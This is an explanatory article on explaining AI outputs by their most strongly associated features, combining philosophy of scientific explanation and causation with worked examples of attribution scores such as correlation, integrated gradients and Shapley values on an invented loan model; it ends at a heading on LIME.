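# Explaining an AI system's behaviour by its most strongly associated features

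## Explaining a system's behaviour by its lower-level features

A reductive explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by citing its lower-level features. For example, a biologist might explain how a cell copies its DNA by describing the strands, the enzymes and their movements. In explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, the lower-level features are usually the few inputs that score highest on some measure of association or influence. They can also be parts inside the system, such as single neurons in a neural network.

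The need for such explanations grew as AI systems became harder to understand. MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs, applied rules that a physician could inspect. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) point out in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* that most machine-learning models have no such rules to inspect, and explaining them often means finding a simpler model that approximates the original. Buijsman (2026) describes two common families of methods, one that calculates which input features mattered most for a particular output and another that looks for the nearest alternative input that would have produced a different output.

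### One loan model, two applicants

Take a bank that wants to know which applicants will repay, and that trains a model on its records of past loans. A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x), and an input feature is one measured component of x. This bank records three: the months an applicant has lived at the current address (t), existing debt as a percentage of yearly income (d), and yearly income in thousands (m). The model is invented, and small enough to print:

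f(x) = 0.50 + 0.004t − 0.010d + 0.002m

The bank lends when the output is at least 0.50.

The output is an estimate of the target, Y, which is the quantity the bank trained the model to predict. Here, Y is whether the applicant repays. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses separate notation for the output and the target, and it is useful to distinguish them in prose too. The bank can compute the output for anyone who fills in the form, but it learns the target only for people it lends to, and only after some years. A feature may have an association (a statistical dependence) with the output, the target, or both, so a claim of association needs to specify which.

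The bank turns down applications from Ana and Ben. The average applicant's output is 0.55, Ana's is 0.30 and Ben's is 0.25. Each effect in the table is how much the output changes when the applicant's own value replaces the average value.

| Input feature | Average | Ana | Effect for Ana | Ben | Effect for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months at address | 40 | 5 | −0.14 | 40 | 0 |
| Debt (% of income) | 20 | 30 | −0.10 | 45 | −0.25 |
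| Income (thousands) | 45 | 40 | −0.01 | 20 | −0.05 |

If the bank reports the top two features, it tells Ana about her address and her debt, and Ben about his debt and his income, although the model is the same for both. These are local explanations because each explains one output. A global explanation covers all the inputs the model might receive. The printed formula is a global explanation of this model.

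Printing the formula for a network with millions of parameters doesn't help anyone understand its behaviour. *ExplainReduce* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to explain the model's behaviour only near one input. The paper's method, also called ExplainReduce, goes partway back towards explaining the whole model. It starts from hundreds of local explanations, each a simple model that holds near one input, and looks for a small subset (five, for example) that still approximates the original model with reasonable accuracy at most points.

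### Reduction in the philosophy of science

The idea of explaining a whole by its lower-level parts is much older than machine learning, and philosophers have developed it mostly through biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates three claims that are often conflated. Ontological reduction is the claim that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. Methodological reduction is the claim that living things should be studied at the lowest possible level. Epistemic reduction is the claim that knowledge about one domain reduces to knowledge about another. None of these claims straightforwardly entails another, so someone can accept that a cell is only molecules and still deny that molecular biology explains everything worth explaining about it.

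Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of epistemic reduction in 1961, as a relation between theories. To reduce a theory T1 to a theory T2, on the textbook version that *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out, one has to do two things. For every concept F in the laws of T1, one builds a concept P in T2 that applies to exactly the same things:

∀x (Fx ⇔ Px)

One then deduces the laws of T1 from the laws of T2 using these bridging statements. The main test case was whether classical genetics reduces to molecular biology in this sense, and many philosophers came to doubt that it does. They turned to explanatory reduction, which requires only that lower-level features explain a higher-level one, without deducing one theory from another.

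*An Ontic Account of Explanatory Reduction in Biology* (Kaiser, 2012) reviews accounts of what makes an explanation reductive in this looser sense. In the simplest, proposed by William Wimsatt in 1976, a reductive explanation accounts for the properties of higher-level entities by the properties and interrelations of lower-level ones. Sahotra Sarkar distinguished three grades of reduction in 1998. In a weak reduction, the explanatory factors merely come from a different realm that the explanation treats as more fundamental. In an abstract hierarchical reduction, the factors also stand lower in an ordering that scientists have independent reasons to accept, as when a geneticist explains the colour of peas by their genes. In a strong reduction, such as the account of DNA copying, that ordering is physical containment, so the factors are spatial parts of the thing whose behaviour is being explained.

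Kaiser objects that weak reduction is too weak to distinguish reductive explanations from others, because every explanation treats some factors as relevant and ignores the rest. This objection applies to AI because picking out the three most important features of a decision only selects factors, which doesn't by itself make an explanation reductive.

On her own account, a reductive explanation must meet two conditions. It must cite only factors at a lower level than the system, and it must treat the parts "in isolation", appealing only to properties and interactions that scientists can discover by studying the parts outside the system. Most reductive explanations also focus on what lies inside the system, but she does not require this. *String Diagrams for Layered Explanations* (2022) expresses the condition about levels mathematically, by translating a process to a lower level of description,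 applying the rules that hold there, and translating the result back up.

### What carries over to a trained model

Ana's debt is an input to the bank's model, not a part of it. Changing the debt changes the output, so it can also be called a cause of the output. Wimsatt's formula and Sarkar's strong reduction both require parts, so a list of inputs fits neither as it stands.

A system's input features are parts of its input. A pixel is part of a photograph, and a debt figure is an entry on a form. Explaining a classifier's output by twenty pixels can fairly be called "reductive", provided one remembers that the explanation breaks down the photograph and not the classifier.

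One of Kaiser's biological cases makes the mismatch clearer. Textbook explanations of how a cell survives start with a signal molecule that arrives from outside and binds to the cell's surface. Enzymes inside the cell then activate one another in a chain, which frees proteins that block cell death. Textbooks give the outside signal little attention. It has to be present at the start, but they leave open where it came from and often exactly which molecule it was. Kaiser calls such a factor a mere input condition. By contrast, a list of input features consists entirely of input conditions and omits everything that happens between their arrival and the output.

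Internal units fit the philosophical accounts much better. A neuron in a network, or a direction in its activation space, is part of the system as an enzyme is part of a cell. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* builds on this similarity and argues that researchers should use the discovery strategies of the life sciences to uncover the functional organisation of AI systems.

Many methods score features one at a time, whether the features are inputs or units, and so have the drawbacks of studying parts in isolation. Biologists who criticise reductionism object to the same practice. Kaiser quotes one of them, Hiroaki Kitano, who compares a catalogue of an organism's genes and proteins to a parts list for an airplane, which is no use for understanding flight until one knows how the parts fit together and interact. When a system's parts behave differently depending on what surrounds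 them, studying them one at a time gives wrong answers, not just incomplete ones.

Philosophers disagree about how far any of this applies to neural networks. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that it applies without much adjustment. According to Prasetya's summary, they examined four standard accounts of scientific explanation and found that on each one, complexity doesn't affect whether something is an explanation, so a complex network is no less explainable than a simple one. Prasetya replies that they left out an influential fifth account. Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that one cannot apply these accounts to deep networks as one would to any natural phenomenon. Even if Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher are right, their result shows that an explanation of a network can exist, but doesn't settle whether a given list of features is one.

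Usage in AI has not settled either. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) attributes "reductive understanding" to an agent whose model derives a property of the target system from a more fundamental theoretical basis. This is closer to Nagel's account of reduction than to a list of loan features.

### How a model becomes a list

To explain an output by its leading features, a person must choose a level of description, score the features at that level, cut the list, and present what remains, losing information at each step.

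Stuart Kauffman observed in 1970 that there is no single way to take a system apart. A biologist divides a cell into one set of parts to explain how it makes proteins and into another to explain how it divides. The choice of parts seems to matter little for Ana, whose form has three entries, though the bank could have merged debt and income into "finances" and reported that. It matters more for images, where many methods produce a heatmap, a picture in which the colour of each pixel shows its score. If a method scores only pixels, an ear or a copyright notice has no score of its own. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts this low level of abstraction as a limitation, because the viewer still has to work out what the bright patch is.

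Scoring each feature separately leaves out how the features combine. Suppose a second bank has a model that outputs 0.30 when an applicant has both less than 12 months at the address and debt above 25 per cent, and 0.54 otherwise. Ana gets 0.30 from this model too, and address and debt again rank highest. At this bank, an average value for either feature would have got her the loan. At the first bank she needed both, because an average time at the address would have raised her score only to 0.44, and an average debt only to 0.40. Yet the two-item list is the same for both banks. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about heatmaps, which do not show whether features are important on their own or only together. Some methods score pairs and larger groups of features, and *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) sorts these methods by whether the order of the features counts,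 but a plain ranked list cannot show their results.

Cutting the list to a selected subset loses little in Ana's case. Subhash and colleagues describe a common check, which is to keep the selected values, reset the others to a baseline and run the model again. When Ana's income is reset to the average, the output changes from 0.30 to 0.31. How much can be cut depends on who will use the list. An applicant who acts on it needs every listed feature to make a difference, and would like the list to be short. Subhash and colleagues contrast this with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who may accept some irrelevant features as long as no important ones are missing.

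The bank then sends Ana a letter that gives its reasons as "time at address; level of debt". The letter leaves out the sizes of the effects and the average applicant with whom the bank compared her. She cannot learn from it that 60 months at her address would have been enough by itself, with an output of 0.52. Subhash and colleagues note that attribution scores do not in themselves provide a way to predict an output from an input. The check with reset values avoids this problem only by running the model.

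Some of this loss is necessary for people to understand the explanation at all. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli observes that explainable AI often puts intelligibility ahead of completeness and sometimes ahead of realism, and he defends this as broadly the right approach. His defence is more convincing for Ana than for an engineer who has to find out why the model fails.

### Behaviour, computation and the world

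Readers can take Ana's list as describing the model's input-output behaviour, its internal computation, or the process in the world that produced the bank's records. A similar ambiguity arises in research on complex systems. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), a review of systems whose elements interact in groups, concludes that scientists must distinguish the mechanism, the behaviour it produces and the representation they choose, because the same behaviour can come from a direct group interaction, hidden variables or a shared environment.

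Ana's list is correct as a description of input-output behaviour. Changing the months or the debt while holding the other inputs fixed moves the output more than changing her income does.

The list doesn't show how the model computes its outputs. The bank's programmers could have written the model as a sum of three terms, or they could have calculated every output in advance and stored the results in a table, so that the program only looks up the right row. Both programs return the same output for every applicant, so any method that works by varying inputs and reading outputs will give them the same scores. Telling them apart requires inspecting how each program works internally.

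The list may be wrong as a description of the world. Suppose that people with secure jobs move house less often and also repay more reliably, but that staying at an address has no influence of its own on repayment. Time at the address is then associated with repayment in the bank's records, so the trained model gives it a weight. The statement "Your short time at this address lowered your score" is true, but "Your short time at this address makes you less likely to repay" is false if it means that moving house caused the lower likelihood. If Ana stays where she is until she reaches 60 months and nothing else about her changes, the model's output will rise above the threshold, but she will be no more likely to repay. Job security, which does affect repayment in this example, cannot appear on anyone's list because the form has no question about it.

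## What makes a factor worth citing

An explanation of an output has to leave out most of what the output depends on. The bank's refusal of Ana depended on her three entries, the weights in the formula, the threshold, the records used in training, and whatever made her move house five months earlier. Philosophers call the choice among such factors causal selection and have proposed several criteria for it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and brought many of these criteria into explainable AI.

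Much of the field still works without criteria for what makes a factor worth citing. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, observe that researchers often define a feature's importance in some technical way, such as having the largest coefficient in a simpler stand-in model, and build an algorithm to compute it. Whether the result makes a good explanation gets much less attention. One way to find out is to check whether a strongly associated feature would meet each criterion.

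### Statistical relevance and difference-making

Wesley Salmon proposed in 1971 that explanations should cite statistically relevant factors. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B when

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

To explain an event, one divides the population by the relevant factors until no further division changes the probability, then reports which group the event belongs to. Schuster and Boge (2025) note in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that factors chosen this way need not be causes.

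The standard hard case is a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm but does nothing to bring the storm about. Suppose that air pressure drops on 200 days out of 1,000. These invented records show how often the barometer fell and how often a storm followed:

| Days | Barometer fell | Storms | Barometer did not fall | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure dropped | 180 | 144 | 20 | 16 |
| Pressure did not drop | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
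| All days | 260 | 148 | 740 | 52 |

Across all days, a storm followed 57 per cent of falling barometer readings and 7 per cent of the others, a strong association. But the storm rate was 80 per cent on days when the pressure dropped and 5 per cent on the remaining days, whatever the barometer did. Salmon's method therefore discards the barometer, but only if pressure is among the recorded factors. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that Salmon's rule requires the probabilistic context to be complete. A bank that doesn't ask about job security cannot guarantee this.

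A strong association with the target is not enough to make a factor worth citing, because the association may disappear when the population is divided further. A factor can also explain a model's output without explaining the target. If a forecasting model takes a barometer reading as an input, changing the reading changes the forecast, so the reading is a fair explanation of the forecast even though it is a bad explanation of the storm.

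Michael Strevens offered a stricter test in *Depth* (2008). He starts with true statements about causes that together entail the event, removes whatever the derivation doesn't need, and makes the remaining statements as general as the derivation allows. The statements that are left describe what made a difference to the event. For Ana, the formula, the threshold and her three entries entail a refusal, but her exact income is more detail than the derivation needs. With 5 months at her address and debt at 30 per cent, the model's output is below 0.50 for every income under 140 thousand. So it made a difference that her income was under 140 thousand, but not that it was exactly 40 thousand.

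Miller describes a beetle species in which either of two mutations makes the wings grow longer at certain temperatures. If a beetle has both mutations, removing one changes nothing, so neither counts as a factor under a plain what-if test. Both count under Strevens's test, because he considers each derivation separately. His difficulty is knowing when to stop generalising. For example, "a stone hit the window" can become "a stone hit the window or an explosion shook it", which still entails that the glass broke. Strevens rules this out by requiring that the cases a statement covers be causally alike, but he then has to say how alike they must be.

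A feature can be strongly associated with a model's output without affecting it. If people with more debt tend to hold more credit cards, the number of cards may be associated with the output of a model that uses debt but never receives the number of cards. A feature can also matter despite a weak association. If a lender's model refuses everyone under 18, and two applicants in ten thousand are that young, age has almost no association with the output overall but may decide both of those cases.

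### Contrast and abnormality

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Peter Lipton's Difference Condition says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Suppose the bank lends to Carla, who has the same income as Ana and has also lived at her address for 5 months, but has debt of 5 per cent. Her output is 0.55. The bank can cite only debt to explain why it refused Ana and accepted Carla. Time at address had the largest effect on Ana's list, but it was the same for both women.

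The same problem arises with images. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of an explanation that cites a bird's beak, feathers, wings and feet, which is poor because a magpie has them too. Strength of association meets Lipton's condition when the score uses the comparison the reader has in mind. Ana's list compared her with the average applicant, but she may have been thinking of Carla.

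Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, doubts that every explanation needs a contrast. If a model is simple enough, printing it fully answers the question "Why did I get this prediction?" A contrast can also leave out what most needs explaining. An applicant who asks a bank which changes to her form would reverse its decision takes the model for granted, although she may have better grounds to challenge the bank's choice of model.

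A related criterion is abnormality. A match needs oxygen to burn, but when a struck match starts a fire, people don't usually cite the oxygen. Miller gives the similar example of the Challenger space shuttle. People explain its 1986 explosion by its faulty seals, because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are not. Germund Hesslow argued that we explain a difference between an object and a reference class, so the factors worth citing are those the reference class lacks. Unlit matches in a drawer are also surrounded by oxygen, so oxygen doesn't explain why the struck match burned. If a factory keeps oxygen out of a chamber, the reference class becomes the chamber in its normal state, and a leak of oxygen is the obvious explanation of a fire there.

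Association scores largely match everyday judgement about what caused the match to light, since both leave out oxygen. In ordinary records, oxygen is present at every strike, so it never varies and cannot be associated with anything. Its association with fire appears once the data include records from the factory chamber, where oxygen is sometimes absent. An engineer who used the ordinary records to learn what a flame requires would wrongly leave out oxygen, even though the score matches everyday judgement.

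Association can fail to identify the factor worth citing when that factor is abnormal because it breaks a rule. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that judgements about causes depend on what ought to happen as well as on what usually does. In an experiment they discuss, a receptionist keeps pens that assistants may take and professors may not, though both often do. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has none when she needs one. Participants mostly named the professor as the cause. A record of who took pens and when the pens ran out would not distinguish the professor from the assistant. Some psychologists reply that the participants were judging blame rather than causation.

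### Stability, specificity and proportionality

On James Woodward's interventionist account, X is a cause of Y if changing X by an outside intervention would change Y. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) applies Woodward's conditions for an explanation to trained models. The explanation must be at least approximately accurate, give the observed output for the observed input, and correctly describe how the output would differ for at least one other input. Nearly every input feature that a model uses can appear in such an explanation, so Woodward needs further criteria to rank causes.

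Stability is the extent to which a relationship holds when background conditions change. Watson discusses a model trained to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients, which assigned a low probability of death to patients with asthma. Doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their risk. Asthma was associated with survival only while doctors kept doing this, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could destroy the association.

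It is hard to decide which background changes count when judging stability. David Lewis described writing a reference that helped one candidate get a job. As a result, a rival took a post elsewhere, married there and had children. The letter was a cause of the children's existence, but a slight change in almost anything else would have broken the connection. During the week when the university made its choice, though, the letter's influence may have been quite stable.

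Specificity is how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's on-off switch and tuning dial both affect what one hears, but only the dial selects among stations. Debt is like the dial because each value shifts the bank's output by a different amount, while a signature the bank requires before processing the form is like the switch. Specificity is the closest of Woodward's three criteria to strength of association, provided the association is measured by changing the cause and not just observing it. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, apply measures from information theory and find specificity more informative than proportionality about whether higher-level causes are autonomous. A less specific cause may still be the one to cite, such as the switch when the radio is silent.

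Proportionality requires a cause to have the right amount of detail. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet target. "The target was red" has the right amount of detail. "The target was scarlet" is too detailed, because she would also have pecked at crimson, and "the target was coloured" is too vague, because she would have ignored blue. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward comments on Hitchcock and describes proportionality as a matter of how fully a causal claim represents the dependencies relevant to an effect.

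Strength of association identifies the right level of generality only if the data include cases where the candidate factors differ. If a pigeon that pecks only at red targets sees 20 scarlet, 20 crimson and 60 blue ones, redness predicts all her pecks, while scarletness predicts only half of them. Without the crimson targets, the two factors predict her pecks equally well.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's criteria favour explanations that are either too low-level or so general that they are nearly vacuous. The pigeon example can illustrate both problems. If the only options are scarlet and blue, "scarlet" matches the pecking as well as any description could. If the explanation must cover every possibility, and the pigeon also pecks when a bell rings, "a red target or a bell" does better than "red". Woodward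 (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulated proportionality in reply to such criticisms.

*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* raises a problem that applies to short feature lists. Proportionality counts against any simplification that loses information about the effect, and naming three features of a model that uses a thousand usually loses some. A short list therefore needs another justification, such as the reader's limited time.

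### Which parts belong to a mechanism

These criteria apply to causes of any kind, including inputs. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a further test for the parts of a system, called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system, changing the component can change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour can change the component. For example, a mouse with a damaged hippocampus is worse at finding its way through a maze, and putting a mouse in a maze changes activity in its hippocampus. Stopping the heart would also ruin the mouse's navigation, but a healthy heart beats in much the same way whether or not the mouse is navigating, so Craver can treat it as a background condition.

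Ana's debt doesn't qualify, because it isn't part of the model. An internal unit could qualify, but association alone isn't enough. A neuron might become active whenever a network labels an image "cat" and yet have no influence on the label. Researchers who explain networks by their internal units therefore also alter those units to see whether the output changes.

The main objection to Craver's test concerns its second direction. Woodward requires an ideal intervention on a cause to affect the supposed effect only through that cause. But the behaviour of a whole consists in what its parts do, so changing the behaviour changes some parts in the same act. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that such interventions therefore cannot be ideal, and that this half of the test cannot be met as Craver stated it. In 2021 Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied that an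 experimenter who puts a mouse in a maze is really changing an input to the mechanism and recording what happens between that input and the resulting behaviour. Their reply keeps the experiments but gives up the idea that the whole acts on its parts.

### How people select causes

Miller's review mostly covers how people explain everyday events to one another. It highlights four findings: people want contrasts, they select one or two causes from many, they respond better to causes than to probabilities, and they fit an explanation to what they believe the listener already knows. The preference for causes over probabilities counts directly against lists of associations. According to Miller, people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless they are also given a cause for it.

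The experiments he reviews show how the selection works. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones who dies in a car accident, then asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read that he had taken an unusual route tended to change the route, and those who read that he had left early tended to change the departure time. In another study, Mr Bianchi comes home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Several events delayed him, including abnormal traffic and his own decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly changed the decision, wherever it came in the sequence.

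Miller also favours Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's measure of responsibility, which gives a cause a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a motion passes by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If it passes by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. Unlike a measure of association, responsibility can be calculated for a single case, without data from a population.

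However, choosing factors by these habits can mislead. People asked why they fear spiders tend to mention the legs and overlook their parents' fear, even though the fear runs in families. An explanation designed only to match such preferences could omit a real influence. Páez similarly worries about approaches that study how people use the word "explanation" but pay little attention to how they ought to use it.

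### Do theories of scientific explanation fit trained models?

All these criteria assume that a model can be explained, and philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation that would be. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that ordinary theories of scientific explanation apply. Their example is an 18-layer network trained on 41,479 mammograms to sort breast tissue into four density categories.

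They show how each of four theories would deal with it:

- On Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, one deduces an event from laws and particular conditions. The network's weights and structure serve as the laws, and the pixel values as the conditions.
- Hempel's inductive-statistical model makes an event probable in the light of statistical laws. Here the training procedure and data explain why the network is usually accurate.
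- Salmon's later causal-mechanical model traces processes and their interactions, which in this case are the signals passing between nodes.
- The new mechanist account describes entities and their activities, such as layers and the operations they perform.

Erasmus and colleagues allow an explanation to be complex and to include some irrelevant detail. If someone explains why salt dissolves and adds that a magician hexed it, the deduction still works, so Erasmus and colleagues count it as an explanation, though a much worse one. This standard is so permissive that even a complete list of weights would meet it, and it gives almost no guidance on which causes to cite. They treat making an explanation more understandable as a separate task, which they call interpretation.

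Páez considers their thesis either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, then every output trivially has one. If an explanation is a true account that somebody can write down, he argues, deep networks do not allow one. Many settings of a network's parameters perform equally well, so he thinks no one can verify which setting produced the output. This is his least convincing argument, because a developer who has the stored model can read its parameters, even if other settings would have fitted the training data equally well.

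Páez's objection about laws is stronger. Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of one network's weights contains only particular facts about that network. Schuster and Boge share this doubt. Páez also argues that a high correlation between certain features and correct predictions explains little, since it holds only because the developers have already checked that the model works. He holds that the signals in a network are numbers and that it contains no genuine mechanism. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the opposite view, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, who hold that networks contain explanations researchers can extract.

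A third position keeps Woodward's method but drops the claim that the factors are causes. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that a trained model is an abstract mathematical object, not identical to any particular computer chip. Electrical events on a chip cause one another, but strictly speaking nothing inside a mathematical function causes anything. We can still ask what the output would have been for a different input, and Buijsman finds that Woodward's conditions on interventions still apply if we replace "cause" with this kind of dependence. Watson calls all such explanations causal but relies on the same what-if questions, so Ana could get the same answer from either.

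Buijsman has to show why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse. Equations have no built-in direction, and some methods start from a desired output and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Buijsman gets the direction from the order of execution, since any computer must have the input before it can calculate the output. The bank can change Ana's output by changing her debt and running the model again, but overwriting the output would leave her debt at 30 per cent.

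## How features are scored

Before a method can list the leading features, it has to give each one an attribution score, a number for its importance to an output or to the model as a whole. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same features in opposite orders. A model with three input features is enough to show this:

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂x₃

For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 3. The feature x₁ adds 2 by itself, while x₂ and x₃ together add 1 only if neither is zero. Suppose x₁ equals 1 in every record of the data, and x₂ and x₃ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is then 3 in a quarter of the records and 2 in the rest.

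### Association across a dataset

The most literal way to find the features most strongly associated with an output is to calculate a correlation. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

r = Cov(xᵢ, f(x)) / (SD(xᵢ) · SD(f(x)))

For x₂, the covariance is 0.125 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.433, so the correlation with the output is about 0.58, and it is the same for x₃. Because x₁ never varies, it has no association with the output (strictly, the formula gives 0/0).

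Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the output. Uncertainty here means the entropy H, measured in bits:

I(xᵢ; f(x)) = H(f(x)) − H(f(x) | xᵢ)

The uncertainty about the output is 0.81 bits when no feature is known. If x₂ is 0, the output is 2, and if x₂ is 1, the output is equally likely to be 2 or 3. Learning x₂ therefore reduces the uncertainty to 0.5 bits on average, so the mutual information between x₂ and the output is 0.31 bits. Mutual information picks up relationships that correlation misses. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the output is x², the correlation is zero even though x completely determines the output.

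Both measures can miss interactions when they score features one at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two fair coin flips differ and 0 if they match. Neither flip alone is associated with the output by either measure, but the two together determine it.

Both also depend on the data as much as on the model. If x₁ were a fair coin too, its correlation with the output would be 0.92, and the correlations of x₂ and x₃ would fall to 0.23, even though the formula for f would be unchanged. Replacing f(x) with the target Y in either formula gives a score that describes only the records, so it would be the same for any other model trained on them.

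### Gradients and integrated gradients

Computing the gradient requires no dataset. Each feature's score is its partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Here the derivatives are 2, x₃ and x₂, so the scores are 2, 1 and 1 at (1, 1, 1), and 2, 0 and 0 at (1, 0, 0).

A gradient measures the model's sensitivity to a feature, which is different from the feature's contribution to the output. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with a linear model. The sensitivity to a feature is its weight wᵢ, which is the same for every input. The contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), where x̃ is a reference point. The effects in the bank's table were contributions, with the average applicant as the reference point. Debt ranks above time at address by sensitivity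 for every applicant, because the weight for debt is 0.010 per percentage point and the weight for time at address is 0.004 per month. If the bank recorded time in years, the second weight would be 0.048 and the order would reverse. Ana's contributions of −0.14 and −0.10 don't depend on the units.

A gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that has a large effect on the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide one output among its features, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, with a gradient of only 0.034.

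Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example with the flattened curve, this method recovers the full 0.993. For the three-feature model with a baseline of zero, the line consists of the points (α, α, α), with α running from 0 to 1. The derivative for x₁ is 2 along the whole line, so x₁ scores 2. The derivatives for x₂ and x₃ are both α, which averages 0.5, so x₂ and x₃ score 0.5 each. The scores add up to 3, the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the method integrates the output's rate of change from one end of the line to the other. In practice, a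 computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. With the baseline (0, 1, 0), the scores would be 2, 0 and 1, because x₂ has the same value in the baseline as in the input and so gets no credit. Similarly, a black baseline image gives a score of zero to every pixel that is black in the photograph, even if the model relies on a black object. The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. If we start from zero and raise x₂ to 1 before raising x₃, instead of following a straight line, x₃ gets all the credit for the product, because raising x₂ changes nothing while x₃ is zero. In the opposite order, x₂ gets all the credit.

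### Removing features and averaging over orders

A more direct test is to set one feature to its baseline value and see how much the output changes. With a baseline of zero, removing x₁ lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing either of the others lowers it from 3 to 2. The scores are again 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, although the output is only 3. The product of x₂ and x₃ is counted twice because removing either feature reduces it to zero.

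Redundant features cause the opposite error. Suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present. If both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so both score zero, like the two beetle mutations. Adding each feature alone to an empty input is only a partial solution, because it gives 2, 0 and 0 for the three-feature model and misses the product.

The Shapley value avoids both errors by considering every order in which the features could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group of cooperating players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S have their present values. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

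φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features. The last bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i. With a baseline of zero, x₁ adds 2 in every order. The feature x₂ adds 1 if it comes after x₃ and nothing if it comes before, so it averages 0.5, as does x₃.

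Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between v with all features present and v with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything scores zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, the scores add too.

The example shows how the proof works. With a zero baseline, the model is the sum of two games. The first has value 2 when x₁ is present, and the second has value 1 when x₂ and x₃ are both present. In the first game, x₂ and x₃ score 0 by the dummy axiom, so x₁ scores 2 by efficiency. In the second, x₁ scores 0 by the dummy axiom, and x₂ and x₃ score 0.5 each by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, the scores for the whole model are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Every possible v is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games like these, so the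 axioms determine the scores for every v.

The four axioms leave v itself open. If missing features are filled in from the data instead of set to zero, the average output with no features known is 2.25. Learning that x₁ is 1 never changes the average, because every record has that value. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises the average from 2.25 to 2.5 if x₃ is unknown, and from 2.5 to 3 if x₃ is already known to be 1, for a mean increase of 0.375. The Shapley values are therefore 0, 0.375 and 0.375. These satisfy all four axioms, as do the values 2, 0.5 and 0.5 obtained by setting missing features to zero.

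Splitting the product evenly also hides the interaction, just as Ana's two-item list was the same for both banks. *Towards Symbolic XAI* gives a similar example, in which a model judges the sentence "That was not bad" to be positive. A method that scores single words gives high scores to "not" and "bad", but each has little influence without the other.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets. SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, made the calculation practical for many models. One version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values from a sample of sets. Another, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values for models built from them.

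### LIME's local linear model

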